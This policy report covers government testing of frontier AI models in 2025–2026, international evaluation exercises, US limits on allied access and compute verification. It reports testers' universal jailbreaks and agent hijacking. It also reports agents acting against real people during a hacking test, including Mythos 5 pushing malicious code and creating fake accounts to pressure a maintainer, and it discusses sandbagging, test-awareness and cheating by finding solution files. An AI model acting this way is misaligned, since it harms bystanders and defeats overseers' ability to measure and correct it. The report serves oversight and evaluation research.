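### What later tests found

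By 2025 the British and American testers were also attacking the models' safeguards, with help from the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic each described this work that September. Both had given the testers access that ordinary customers do not get, such as versions of a model without some of its safeguards.

CAISI's engineers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The testers also got past Anthropic's safeguards with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for almost any forbidden request. In response, Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of only blocking that method.

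The 2026 tests concentrated on hacking. In the spring, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 95 exercises in breaking into deliberately flawed software. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes the exercises as having four levels of difficulty. On the hardest level, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4%, while Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release, solved 68.6%.

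AISI's experts also needed only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. The British government therefore had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the new safeguards worked.

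In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cooperation was easy because neither government was checking the other. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), came out a week after the model did. The testers asked each model to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, while the strongest models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

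The testers also placed Kimi K3 in The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying any of this.

The American models in the comparison ran with their outer safeguards switched off so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The figures therefore compare abilities, and are weak evidence of which model would be more useful to a criminal with only the public version. The simulated network also has no defenders or alarms.

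Testing can cause harm. On 3 August 2026 UK AISI told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test that began on 25 July. AISI identified 19 such events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's model. AISI acknowledged in its incident report that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It tightened the security of its tests and later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had carried out an unauthorised software supply-chain attack. A company that gives a foreign government access to its model thus relies on that government to contain the model, and AISI's reports gave the companies some way to judge whether AISI could do so.

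### The Network and its joint exercises

AISI has several partnerships, the closest with CAISI. Another is the network founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains that in December 2025 the members replaced "safety" in the name with measurement, evaluation and science, and Britain became coordinator. Members practise testing together on models that anyone can obtain, but do not inspect one another.

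American, British and Singaporean staff ran the first exercise in October and November 2024, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the three teams' scores on the same primary-school mathematics problems differed by more than five percentage points. The teams exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together to find out why. Their programs had extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore corrected its score from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to Britain's 94.8% and America's 96.4%.

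The teams' scores on a reading test also differed, this time without anyone having made a mistake. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent time refining its instructions, and the model scored 82.7. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore's test and 73.3 in Britain's. The British and American scores were more than nine points apart, though the two teams reported statistical errors of only 0.4 and 0.3 points. Those errors account for chance but not for differences between teams' methods.

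The second exercise, in early 2025, tested whether safeguards work in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that Singapore ran the tests on two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Native speakers at the other institutes judged the answers. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and the models sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems to see whether the computing environment affected the results.

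The third exercise, published in July 2025, involved nine institutes but not the United States. It covered AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out tasks. Singapore led tests of fraud and leaks of personal information in nine languages, and Britain led tests of hacking. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the better of two models behaved safely in about 46% of the fraud and leak tasks and the other in about 23%. Each model did 156 tasks in each language, so a difference of two percentage points within a language is about three tasks.

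Two other models also graded the answers, and their grades differed from the human grades in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language. The models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and were usually more lenient than the human graders. One classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

In the hacking tests, faults in the test environment, such as missing files, appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. A stronger model might have found a way around them, but the faults may have made these two look less capable than they were. The published report's analysis also shows that Model E did worse as the testers raised temperature, a setting that makes answers more random, but its key findings attribute the decline to Model F. An ally that received only the key findings would have drawn the wrong conclusion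 about both models.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compared the documented roles of all ten members in these exercises and found that the institutes leading each exercise always ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote new tasks on phishing and impersonation for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran and scored them. Canada, a far richer country, also has no record of running a model in any of the exercises. An institute that only translates questions and marks answers can judge the answers it sees, but it has to trust its partner about which model produced them and under what settings.

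### The guidance of July 2026

The Network (NAAIMES) completed its first guidance on testing in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside testers who use existing tests that a computer can mark. It recommends that testers decide in advance what they want to measure, repeat each question several times and publish the margin of error. It also recommends keeping complete logs that record the model's version and supplier, the version of the test code and every setting. The American, British and Singaporean teams had needed these details in 2024 to explain why their scores differed.

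The guidance warns testers not to adjust their methods on the questions they will use for the final score, because the methods may then work only on those questions. It suggests practising on a handful of questions, refining the method on 70% to 80% of the rest, and saving the remaining 20% to 30% for the reported result.

The document does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how a model tends to behave, or the interpretation of results. AISI's most consequential findings about American models came from attacking safeguards and testing agents. The members agreed on how to conduct the simplest tests and plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

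Members still disagree about how much to publish. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records agreement that others should be able to repeat a test, but leaves open what testers should keep secret. Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible except dangerous material, such as questions about chemical weapons or working jailbreaks. Allies therefore have the least published evidence about tests that involve such material, which are the ones they would most want to check.

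### What a test can verify

A test can verify a claim about one version of a model under stated conditions. Even then the result has a margin of error, which is wide when attempts are few. Suppose British testers ask a model to carry out a forbidden task 50 times, and it succeeds 3 times. A common way to estimate the range of true success rates that fit this result, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

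[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the observed rate, 0.06, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence level. The formula gives a range of about 2% to 16%.

If Canadian testers try the same task on the same model and succeed 6 times in 50, their 12% success rate is twice the British rate but still inside the British range. If both teams were measuring exactly the same thing, their nine successes would split at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about half the time. The Canadians would have needed 11 successes for the difference to pass the usual threshold for ruling out chance. With 500 attempts each, 30 British and 60 Canadian successes would give ranges of about 4% to 8% and 9% to 15%, and the two governments would need to explain the difference.

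Many published tests of dangerous abilities use far fewer attempts because a single run of a long task is expensive. AISI, for example, gave each model ten attempts at The Last Ones.

| Model | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | True rates consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 6% to 51% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 | 31% to 83% |
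| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1 | 2% to 40% |

The ranges overlap too much to rank GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview on this test alone. The average number of steps a model completes is more informative because it distinguishes a run that fails at step 30 from one that fails at step 3.

### Gaps between the test and the claim

Companies keep changing their models after testing ends. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview about a month after the first. The newer version completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. A government that relied on the April result would have underestimated the May version.

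A tester who reaches a model over the internet also cannot see which version is answering. The company may have compressed it to save money or set it up wrongly. NAAIMES recommends comparing results on a few practice questions with the developer's published scores and investigating any large discrepancy. This is a sensible way to catch accidents, but a tester who keeps adjusting a setup until it matches the developer's scores can no longer use it to check whether those scores are accurate. Access to the developer's own computers, perhaps through the compute audits that some researchers propose, would provide better evidence of which version is running.

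People also usually use a model through a product that adds instructions, filters and tools. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that most research has tested the model, although users experience the benefits and risks through the product. Hospitals in Singapore and London may run the same American model with different filters, so a British test of the model's safeguards may not apply to either.

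Test results also depend on "elicitation", the work of getting a model to show what it can do through better instructions, more attempts, useful tools or more computing power. The reading test of 2024 showed that changing the instructions alone could shift a score by nine points. In the 2025 exercise, Seah and colleagues found that doubling the computing limit for each attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) produced almost no additional successes. By 2026, however, UK AISI was finding that higher limits did change the measured ability of recent models. A limit that was ample for an older model may now make a dangerous newer one look harmless.

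A model that completes an attack in a test is capable of it, but a failed attempt shows only that the testers, with the tools and budget they had, did not get the model to succeed. Governments most want to verify claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and those claims depend on failed attempts.

The tests a team can run depend on its access to the model. If a model refuses dangerous requests, testers usually need to switch off its safeguards to find out whether it has the knowledge to answer them, which they cannot do with the public version. Before releasing Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, Anthropic gave AISI early copies so that it could study whether the models would sabotage safety research if the company used them as researchers. AISI could not have run this study before release without the company's help. Adan and colleagues point out that developers decide who receives such access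 and in what form, so they set the limits on tests of their own models. Israel also set the limits on inspections of its nuclear site at Dimona, although developers have allowed AISI far better instruments than Israel allowed the inspectors.

Finally, a model may behave differently because it is being tested. In the Network's agent exercise, one agent produced false personal data while remarking that people should use "such simulations responsibly". In April 2026 AISI put an agent in an isolated test environment, and despite precautions it worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity. NAAIMES warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Some models could also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI has held a contest between teams to compare ten ways of detecting it.

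Models can also get inflated scores by cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. A model might, for example, find a solution file that someone left in the test environment. Testers catch this by reading logs of what the model did. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) sets out methods that AISI and CAISI staff worked on together for reading these logs at scale. The methods are one of the more useful products of the alliance, because an ally with the logs can look for cheating without access to the model.

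### Testing by consent and testing by law

American companies still choose whether to take part in their own government's tests. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the leading companies agreed in May 2026 to submit models to a CAISI-led group before release, but the administration did not disclose the terms. An executive order in June called for a framework for testing models' hacking abilities. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials completed it by August and that companies can decline to take part. Foreign testers are in an even weaker position. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September without letting the UK's AISI test it first.

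The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, legal authority over general-purpose models from any country if their developers offer them in the Union. Article 91 lets the Commission require a developer to supply documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if that information is insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. The Act presumes such risks in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. For these evaluations, the Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including its source code.

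A developer that refuses access or supplies false information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from sale in the Union.

Developers' duties under these rules began in August 2025, but models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's power to enforce the rules, so that power was four months old in December 2026. The Commission does not have to announce its requests for information or access, so it could use this power for some time before outsiders learned of it. The AI Office gained some practice in the Network's 2025 exercise, when it ran hacking tests on two open models alongside Britain and Australia.

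Most developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The code requires them to test their own models and, as NAAIMES notes, to show that the tests are valid and that others can reproduce them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The American government's objections are broader. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. The Act's tests depend on how much computing power a developer used, regardless of its nationality, but American companies build most of the models above the threshold and so bear most of the cost of compliance. A demand for source code also raises the fear of leaks to competitors,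 as nuclear inspections did among West German firms in the 1960s. The Act obliges officials to keep trade secrets confidential, but this may not reassure a company that cannot inspect the officials' security.

The Commission has less access to AI models than its Euratom inspectors have to nuclear plants. The AI Office has to give reasons for requesting access, and the computers it wants to examine may be in the United States. The Commission's leverage comes from the size of the European market, so a developer can avoid evaluation by keeping a model out of Europe. Companies are most likely to hold back their most dangerous models.

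Companies also give different kinds of access when they are compelled than when they volunteer. A company under a legal order will probably have its lawyers review the order and then supply only what it specifies. The companies that worked with AISI and CAISI volunteered prototypes and explained how their safeguards worked, because they wanted to learn about weaknesses before criminals found them. Legal powers are more useful against a company that does not want to be tested. Europe could have both kinds of access if its officials built good working relationships with developers and kept their legal powers in reserve. The Act allows this, since the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with a developer before demanding access.

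### Accepting an ally's results or repeating the tests

If every ally tested every model, developers would face ten sets of requests in the few weeks before a release. Ten governments would each need experts in weapons, biology and hacking, and each would hold test questions that could help an attacker. These are good reasons to divide the work. Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* offered developers one version of this, in which a company would test its model once, with Scale, and share the results with institutes around the world.

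When several governments rely on a single test, they all inherit its mistakes. In 2024 a government that relied on Singapore's first mathematics result would have underestimated the model's score by about six points, and nobody would have noticed without the British and American scores to compare. The testing government may also have its own interests. CAISI (2026) has said it will advocate for American interests in the Network, and an American agency may be slow to publicise a flaw in an American product that allied ministries are about to buy. AISI has a similar conflict of interest whenever it wants to keep a company's goodwill.

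Repeating a test helps most if the second team uses its own code and questions, so that it does not repeat the first team's errors. Allies do not need to repeat every test, because rerunning a random sample can expose faults in a partner's results, just as random visits to data centres can. Any ally with enough computing power can rerun a sample without permission if the model's weights are public, as Kimi K3's are. For other models, the developer has to agree or the European Commission has to order the test.

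Allies could also focus repeat testing on findings that a model cannot do something. If AISI reports that a model broke into a simulated network, Canada can check this by reading the log, which shows each command and its effect. If AISI reports a jailbreak, Canada can try it. A finding that a model could not do something can't be checked this way, so it is worth paying a second team to try new approaches. Governments are often tempted instead to question an ally's alarming results and accept its reassuring ones.

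## American limits on allied access to AI models in 2026

AISI tests American models with the companies' permission, and in 2026 the US government showed it could override that permission. In June the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, and lifted the ban 18 days later. In September the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them.

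### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse, especially for hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for using its best hacking models in defence.

In 2026 Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its AI models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered the company's own foreign employees. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's country. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent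 the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department had restricted chip exports for years, but this was the first export control on specific AI models, as Chow noted in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (2026).

Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed a way to determine who was foreign.

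The letter cited national security and gave no details. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model into identifying several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Three less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the exploit, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the order denied allies an ability they could already get elsewhere, including from China. The government's reason for the order was too vague to check. Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing the problem as minor, but its claim is precise enough for outsiders to test.

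### Allied reactions and the end of the ban

As Anthropic described it, the ban made no exception for allies. It covered AISI's British staff like any other foreign nationals, although AISI had helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, alongside American officials and private testers. The McMahon Act had shut Britain out of atomic secrets just as abruptly, and Congress took 12 years to relax it. This ban could be lifted faster, because the department imposed it by letter and can reverse it the same way.

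Canada's government had received access to Mythos earlier that month. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) reports that Canadians took the order as a sign that middle powers needed guaranteed access to foreign models and that relying on American technology was risky. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called it a "massive wake-up call". Cohere sells its own models, so it stands to gain if governments reach the same conclusion.

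Anthropic worked with American officials on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and trained it to recognise the Amazon technique. The classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is awkward for the Commerce Department, because CAISI is part of it and the order was based on a supposed weakness in the old safeguards.

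On 26 June the US government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Glasswing's foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic no longer needed an export licence. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, reports that in exchange the company agreed to look for and address security risks, help write standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also promised American officials earlier access to its most significant models, staff to work beside their testers, and computing power for their research. It made these promises only to the US government, so the settlement gave allied governments no new right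 to examine a model or to be told why they might lose access to one.

Anthropic did not object to the principle of government control. It argued that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and that the June order did not follow one. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of a jailbreak. The draft has four measures:

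- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily other people could find it

Testers from allied countries such as Britain and the United States could each score the same jailbreak on such a scale and discuss any differences, much as the Network's members did with their mathematics results in 2024. In June, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison with other models was correct. A government that still wanted to suspend the model would then have had to justify doing so on one of the other three measures or on grounds outside the scale.

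### The hold on British testing

In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only, without giving it to AISI beforehand. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) and *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) both describe this as the first time the company had left the institute out. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

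On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

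AISI's record makes it hard to accept that American officials denied Britain access to models until after release. The institute worked on Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, in the same weeks as American testers, and the two governments had tested models jointly since 2024. American officials may have seen some of those models first.

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two days before the Politico story. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that AISI would not get to test the new models and counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. British testers could still use any model on public sale, but they would get it no earlier than criminals did, and only with its safeguards on.

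The White House had made a request, not an order, so the companies could have refused, but they had reasons to comply. The same administration had taken Fable 5 off the market with one letter. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the government had to approve the lists of partners for Anthropic's Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme, Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Anthropic appears to have complied with the September request as well.

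### Britain's response and the reversal

British officials were restrained in public. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model. Prime Minister Andy Burnham met President Donald Trump at the United Nations on 22 September, and said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI while Britain held the G20 presidency.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that Washington had reversed its position and that developers could again give AISI models before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the change as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented, so the reversal is less well supported than the request, which a British official had confirmed. Two days after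 the *Telegraph* report, Britain renewed its AI security partnership with Canada.

AISI has continued to study American models. During one of its hacking tests in July, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders, submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. On 23 October AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which describes experiments that recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The team found similar results in models from other companies.

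These experiments show that AISI kept access to a model that partners had used since June. They cannot show whether companies have resumed giving AISI new models before release, the practice Washington had stopped. The reversal, as reported, allows companies to share models early but does not require it. AISI again depends on each company's goodwill, as it did before September, but everyone now knows that the White House can ask for a delay.

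### The case for American review first

A model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first. If American agencies and companies have it to themselves for a few weeks, they can repair their systems before others can use it to attack them. Each new holder, even a friendly one, adds a place where a spy or thief might steal the model or learn how to defeat its safeguards. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), also a Reuters report, says the White House made the request while weighing the cyber risks of more capable models after a series of incidents.

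AISI's accident in July gives this argument some support, although the officials quoted did not cite it. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) calls the incident serious but says it caused no real-world harm, and describes extensive work since then on security, isolation and monitoring. After a foreign tester had just lost control of an American model, the US government could reasonably want to know that the repairs worked before sending another. It could have asked Britain to demonstrate them, which would have been a check on AISI's security with a clear way to pass, but the September request applied regardless of what AISI did.

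The security argument for limiting allied access is strongest for a model like Mythos 5.1, which only selected organisations may use. It is weaker for a model about to go on general sale. A short head start before release could still help American defenders, but keeping British testers out until then protects little, because millions of people will soon be able to use the model.

Some Americans might also say that their government, as the regulator of these companies, should routinely examine their models first. Allies do the same with their own products. But the American government could go first without excluding allies, and the two institutes had shown in 2024 that both governments could examine a model at the same time.

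### What waiting costs the second tester

Part of what AISI loses is testing time. Suppose a company allows four weeks of testing before releasing a model, and a team has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw in each week it works. If an American and a British team both work for all four weeks, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is about 94%. If the Americans take the first three weeks and the British only the last, that chance falls to about 76%, and Britain's own chance falls from about 76% to 30%.

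These figures assume that the teams make their discoveries independently. If they did not, Britain would lose less by waiting, as long as the Americans shared everything they found. The company could also postpone the release to give both teams their full four weeks, though it would lose sales.

American control over timing also means that an ally does not know why it is waiting. American officials might extend their review because they are busy, because the model is unusually capable, or because they have found a flaw they want to fix before a foreign government sees it. The developer may also change the model during the delay. AISI would then test a version that its American counterparts had already helped to correct, and Britain would learn less from a clean result about how often the company's models arrive with serious faults.

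A fixed rule would remove much of this difficulty. If the American review always ended after, say, ten days, and AISI then received the same version and a list of changes, a delay would reveal nothing about the model. Britain could also see at once whether Washington had kept to the rule. The reported details of the September request did not include an end date.

The European Commission's legal powers would not have filled the gap, because Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 in the EU.

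### The G7 and the Call for Control

Several allies looked for safety in joint statements. The G7 discussed AI at Evian, France, in June, while a plan for "trusted partners" was under consideration. A list of trusted partners can settle who may use a model, but being on it does not by itself entitle a government to examine the model or verify its developer's claims. Such status is also insecure, as Singapore found in November when Washington listed it as a diversion risk.

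President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway organised a broader appeal, launched on 21 September with 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the press release *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The list in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) includes the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore and the European Commission. By the next day the number of countries had reached 21, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), which notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent. The appeal came out three days before Politico revealed the hold on British testing, so it cannot have been a response to that report.

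The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI passes agreed capability thresholds.

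All three requests concern verification, but the signatories did not promise to open anything of their own to inspection. They also did not specify who would count as a qualified evaluator or whether a government could make an evaluator wait. Most of the leading developers are in the United States, whose president did not sign. Whether the demand for mandatory testing succeeds therefore depends on what the signatories require of companies that sell in their markets, and on whether those companies comply or leave.

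### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris that also covered independent evaluation. Its published versions list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and neither includes Google or Meta. Only the Canadian list includes the Japanese company Sakana AI. The declaration remained open to new signatories, which may explain some of the differences.

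The wording also varies between versions. In the version on the French presidency's website, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Dutch text has the same words, but the Canadian text ends the list at risk management. The difference has little practical effect, because the full Dutch text doesn't use the word "verification" again, even in its commitments.

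Some of those commitments are still specific enough to check. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Policymakers promised whistleblowers secure, confidential channels. Outsiders can see whether the repository and the channels exist, and an ally could use them to check what a company or government has told it.

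The commitment on access is much looser. Developers agreed to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in a way consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". If Anthropic held another model back from AISI because the White House had asked it to, it could say that the request was an existing arrangement, and Britain would have trouble showing that the company had broken the commitment.

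In the declaration, governments agreed to ensure that companies comply with safety standards recognised by the competent national authorities, under those authorities' oversight. Each country therefore supervises its own companies, and the declaration gives no signatory a right to examine how well another does so. The signatories also recognised the value of sharing timely information about incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

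The two texts also drew on different groups of allies. The table shows which of the Network's ten members appear on the Finnish launch list for the Call for Control and on the Dutch list for the Paris Declaration.

| Network member | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Declaration, list of 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | No |
| Britain | No | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Yes (Commission) | No |
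| France | No | Yes |
| Japan | No | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | No |
| South Korea | No | No |
| United States | No | No |

Only Canada is on both lists. Germany, which has no seat of its own in the Network, signed the September text but is not on the November lists. Governments that agree about independent testing have thus not yet all signed the same document, and the government that can delay the tests has signed neither text.

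Britain has meanwhile continued to make agreements with one partner at a time. On 12 November it issued a joint statement with Norway, its partner in the warhead experiments. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers computing power, defence, AI security and international governance. Norway can offer Britain expertise and a second opinion, but the models AISI most needs to see are still American.

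## Proposals for checking computing power and training runs

Checks on computing power could begin while a developer is still training a model, earlier than the tests that Washington delayed in September. An ally would learn from them how many chips the developer has, what those chips are being used for, and whether the developer's account of a training run is true.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2025) builds its proposals around chips because data and algorithms are much easier to copy. Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). Most of the methods come from research on treaties between rivals, so their designers assume a state will go to great lengths to cheat.

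### Six layers of checking

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. First, inspectors must confirm that a developer's declared code and data produced the declared model, and that the model passes the tests the rules require. Second, they must confirm that the developer is doing no other significant computing, by accounting for all the chips in known data centres and looking for undeclared ones.

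Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two use devices attached to the chips from outside, one to tap the cables between them and the other to measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviewed staff, and national intelligence agencies. In principle, each layer could verify compliance by itself if states built it fully. The proposal covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so it would not affect smaller users.

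Several verification methods together catch more cheating than one. If three independent methods each miss a violation 40% of the time, all three will miss it only about 6% of the time. But if each also wrongly flags 5% of honest partners, about 14% of honest partners will be flagged at least once.

### Declaring chips and finding undeclared ones

Verification would start with each government declaring the data centres on its territory, along with each one's operator, power use, and number and type of chips. Inspectors could compare the list with chipmakers' sales records and check serial numbers at sites chosen at random. Between visits, location checks on the chips could show whether any had moved.

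Sales records cover most chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI research that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The chips' locations are harder to identify. Epoch AI found the sites of only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

Satellites can help find large data centres, mainly because of their distinctive cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellite surveillance reliably finds sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. They conclude that as dangerous models came to need less compute, hidden sites would be the first part of the problem to become unmanageable.

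Allied governments could share planning permits and applications for grid connections, which are better sources than satellite images. These records could reveal a five-megawatt site that looks like a warehouse from above. Declarations and records would expose how many chips each company has, which is commercially sensitive, but nothing about its models. Governments could begin collecting them now, though they would show only how much computing a country could do and not what the computing is used for.

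### Telling training from other uses

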